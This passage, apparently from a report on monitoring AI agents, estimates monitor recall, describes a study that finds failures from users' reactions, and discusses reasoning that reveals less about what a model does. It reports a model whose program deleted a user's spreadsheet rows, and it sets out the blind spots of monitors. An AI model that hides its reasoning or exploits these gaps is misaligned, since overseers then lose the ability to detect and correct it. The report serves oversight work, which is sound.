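A random audit of the runs that the monitor passed as harmless could reveal what it misses, but this is very slow for rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, a monitor with 80% recall misses one about every five days in the example fleet. If people carefully read 10,000 unflagged runs a day, they would find one missed failure every 500 days on average.

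Operators can also compare the monitor with an independent source of reports. If users complain about 50 failures and the monitor flagged 40 of them, its recall is about 80% for failures that users notice. OpenAI's monitor flagged every problem the company's employees had reported on their own, along with others. This suggests that the monitor catches conspicuous failures, but it is little evidence that it catches the ones employees would overlook.

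*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find failures from users' reactions without deciding in advance what to look for. AI judges search ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood gets worse, assess whether the model's behaviour might be the cause, and group the problems they find. Conversations where the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one case, the user's request was ambiguous and the model wrote a program that deleted whole rows of a spreadsheet. The fault became visible only when the user complained that all the data had gone.

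When an always-on agent fails, people's reactions may come late or never reach its record. A user who sleeps through a bad run can't react until morning, and someone outside the conversation, such as a stranger who receives a confidential file, leaves no reaction in the agent's record.

Recall can also fall when the developer replaces the model. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning work only if that reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI found that the reasoning had become less reliable for this purpose in GPT-6 Astra, the model behind its dots. According to the model's safety documentation, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI would soon have much less confidence in detecting many forms of misbehaviour with its current systems if the trend continued. *Technical primer*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute on December 2, 2026, describes the limits of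 many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

An operator can at least repeat its calculations with pessimistic values, such as 10% recall. Monitoring every run in the example fleet would then take ten days instead of 1.3 to catch a failure that occurs once in a million runs, and would still miss 90% of such failures. Ten million trajectories without an alert would be compatible with 1,050 of the most severe failures a year.
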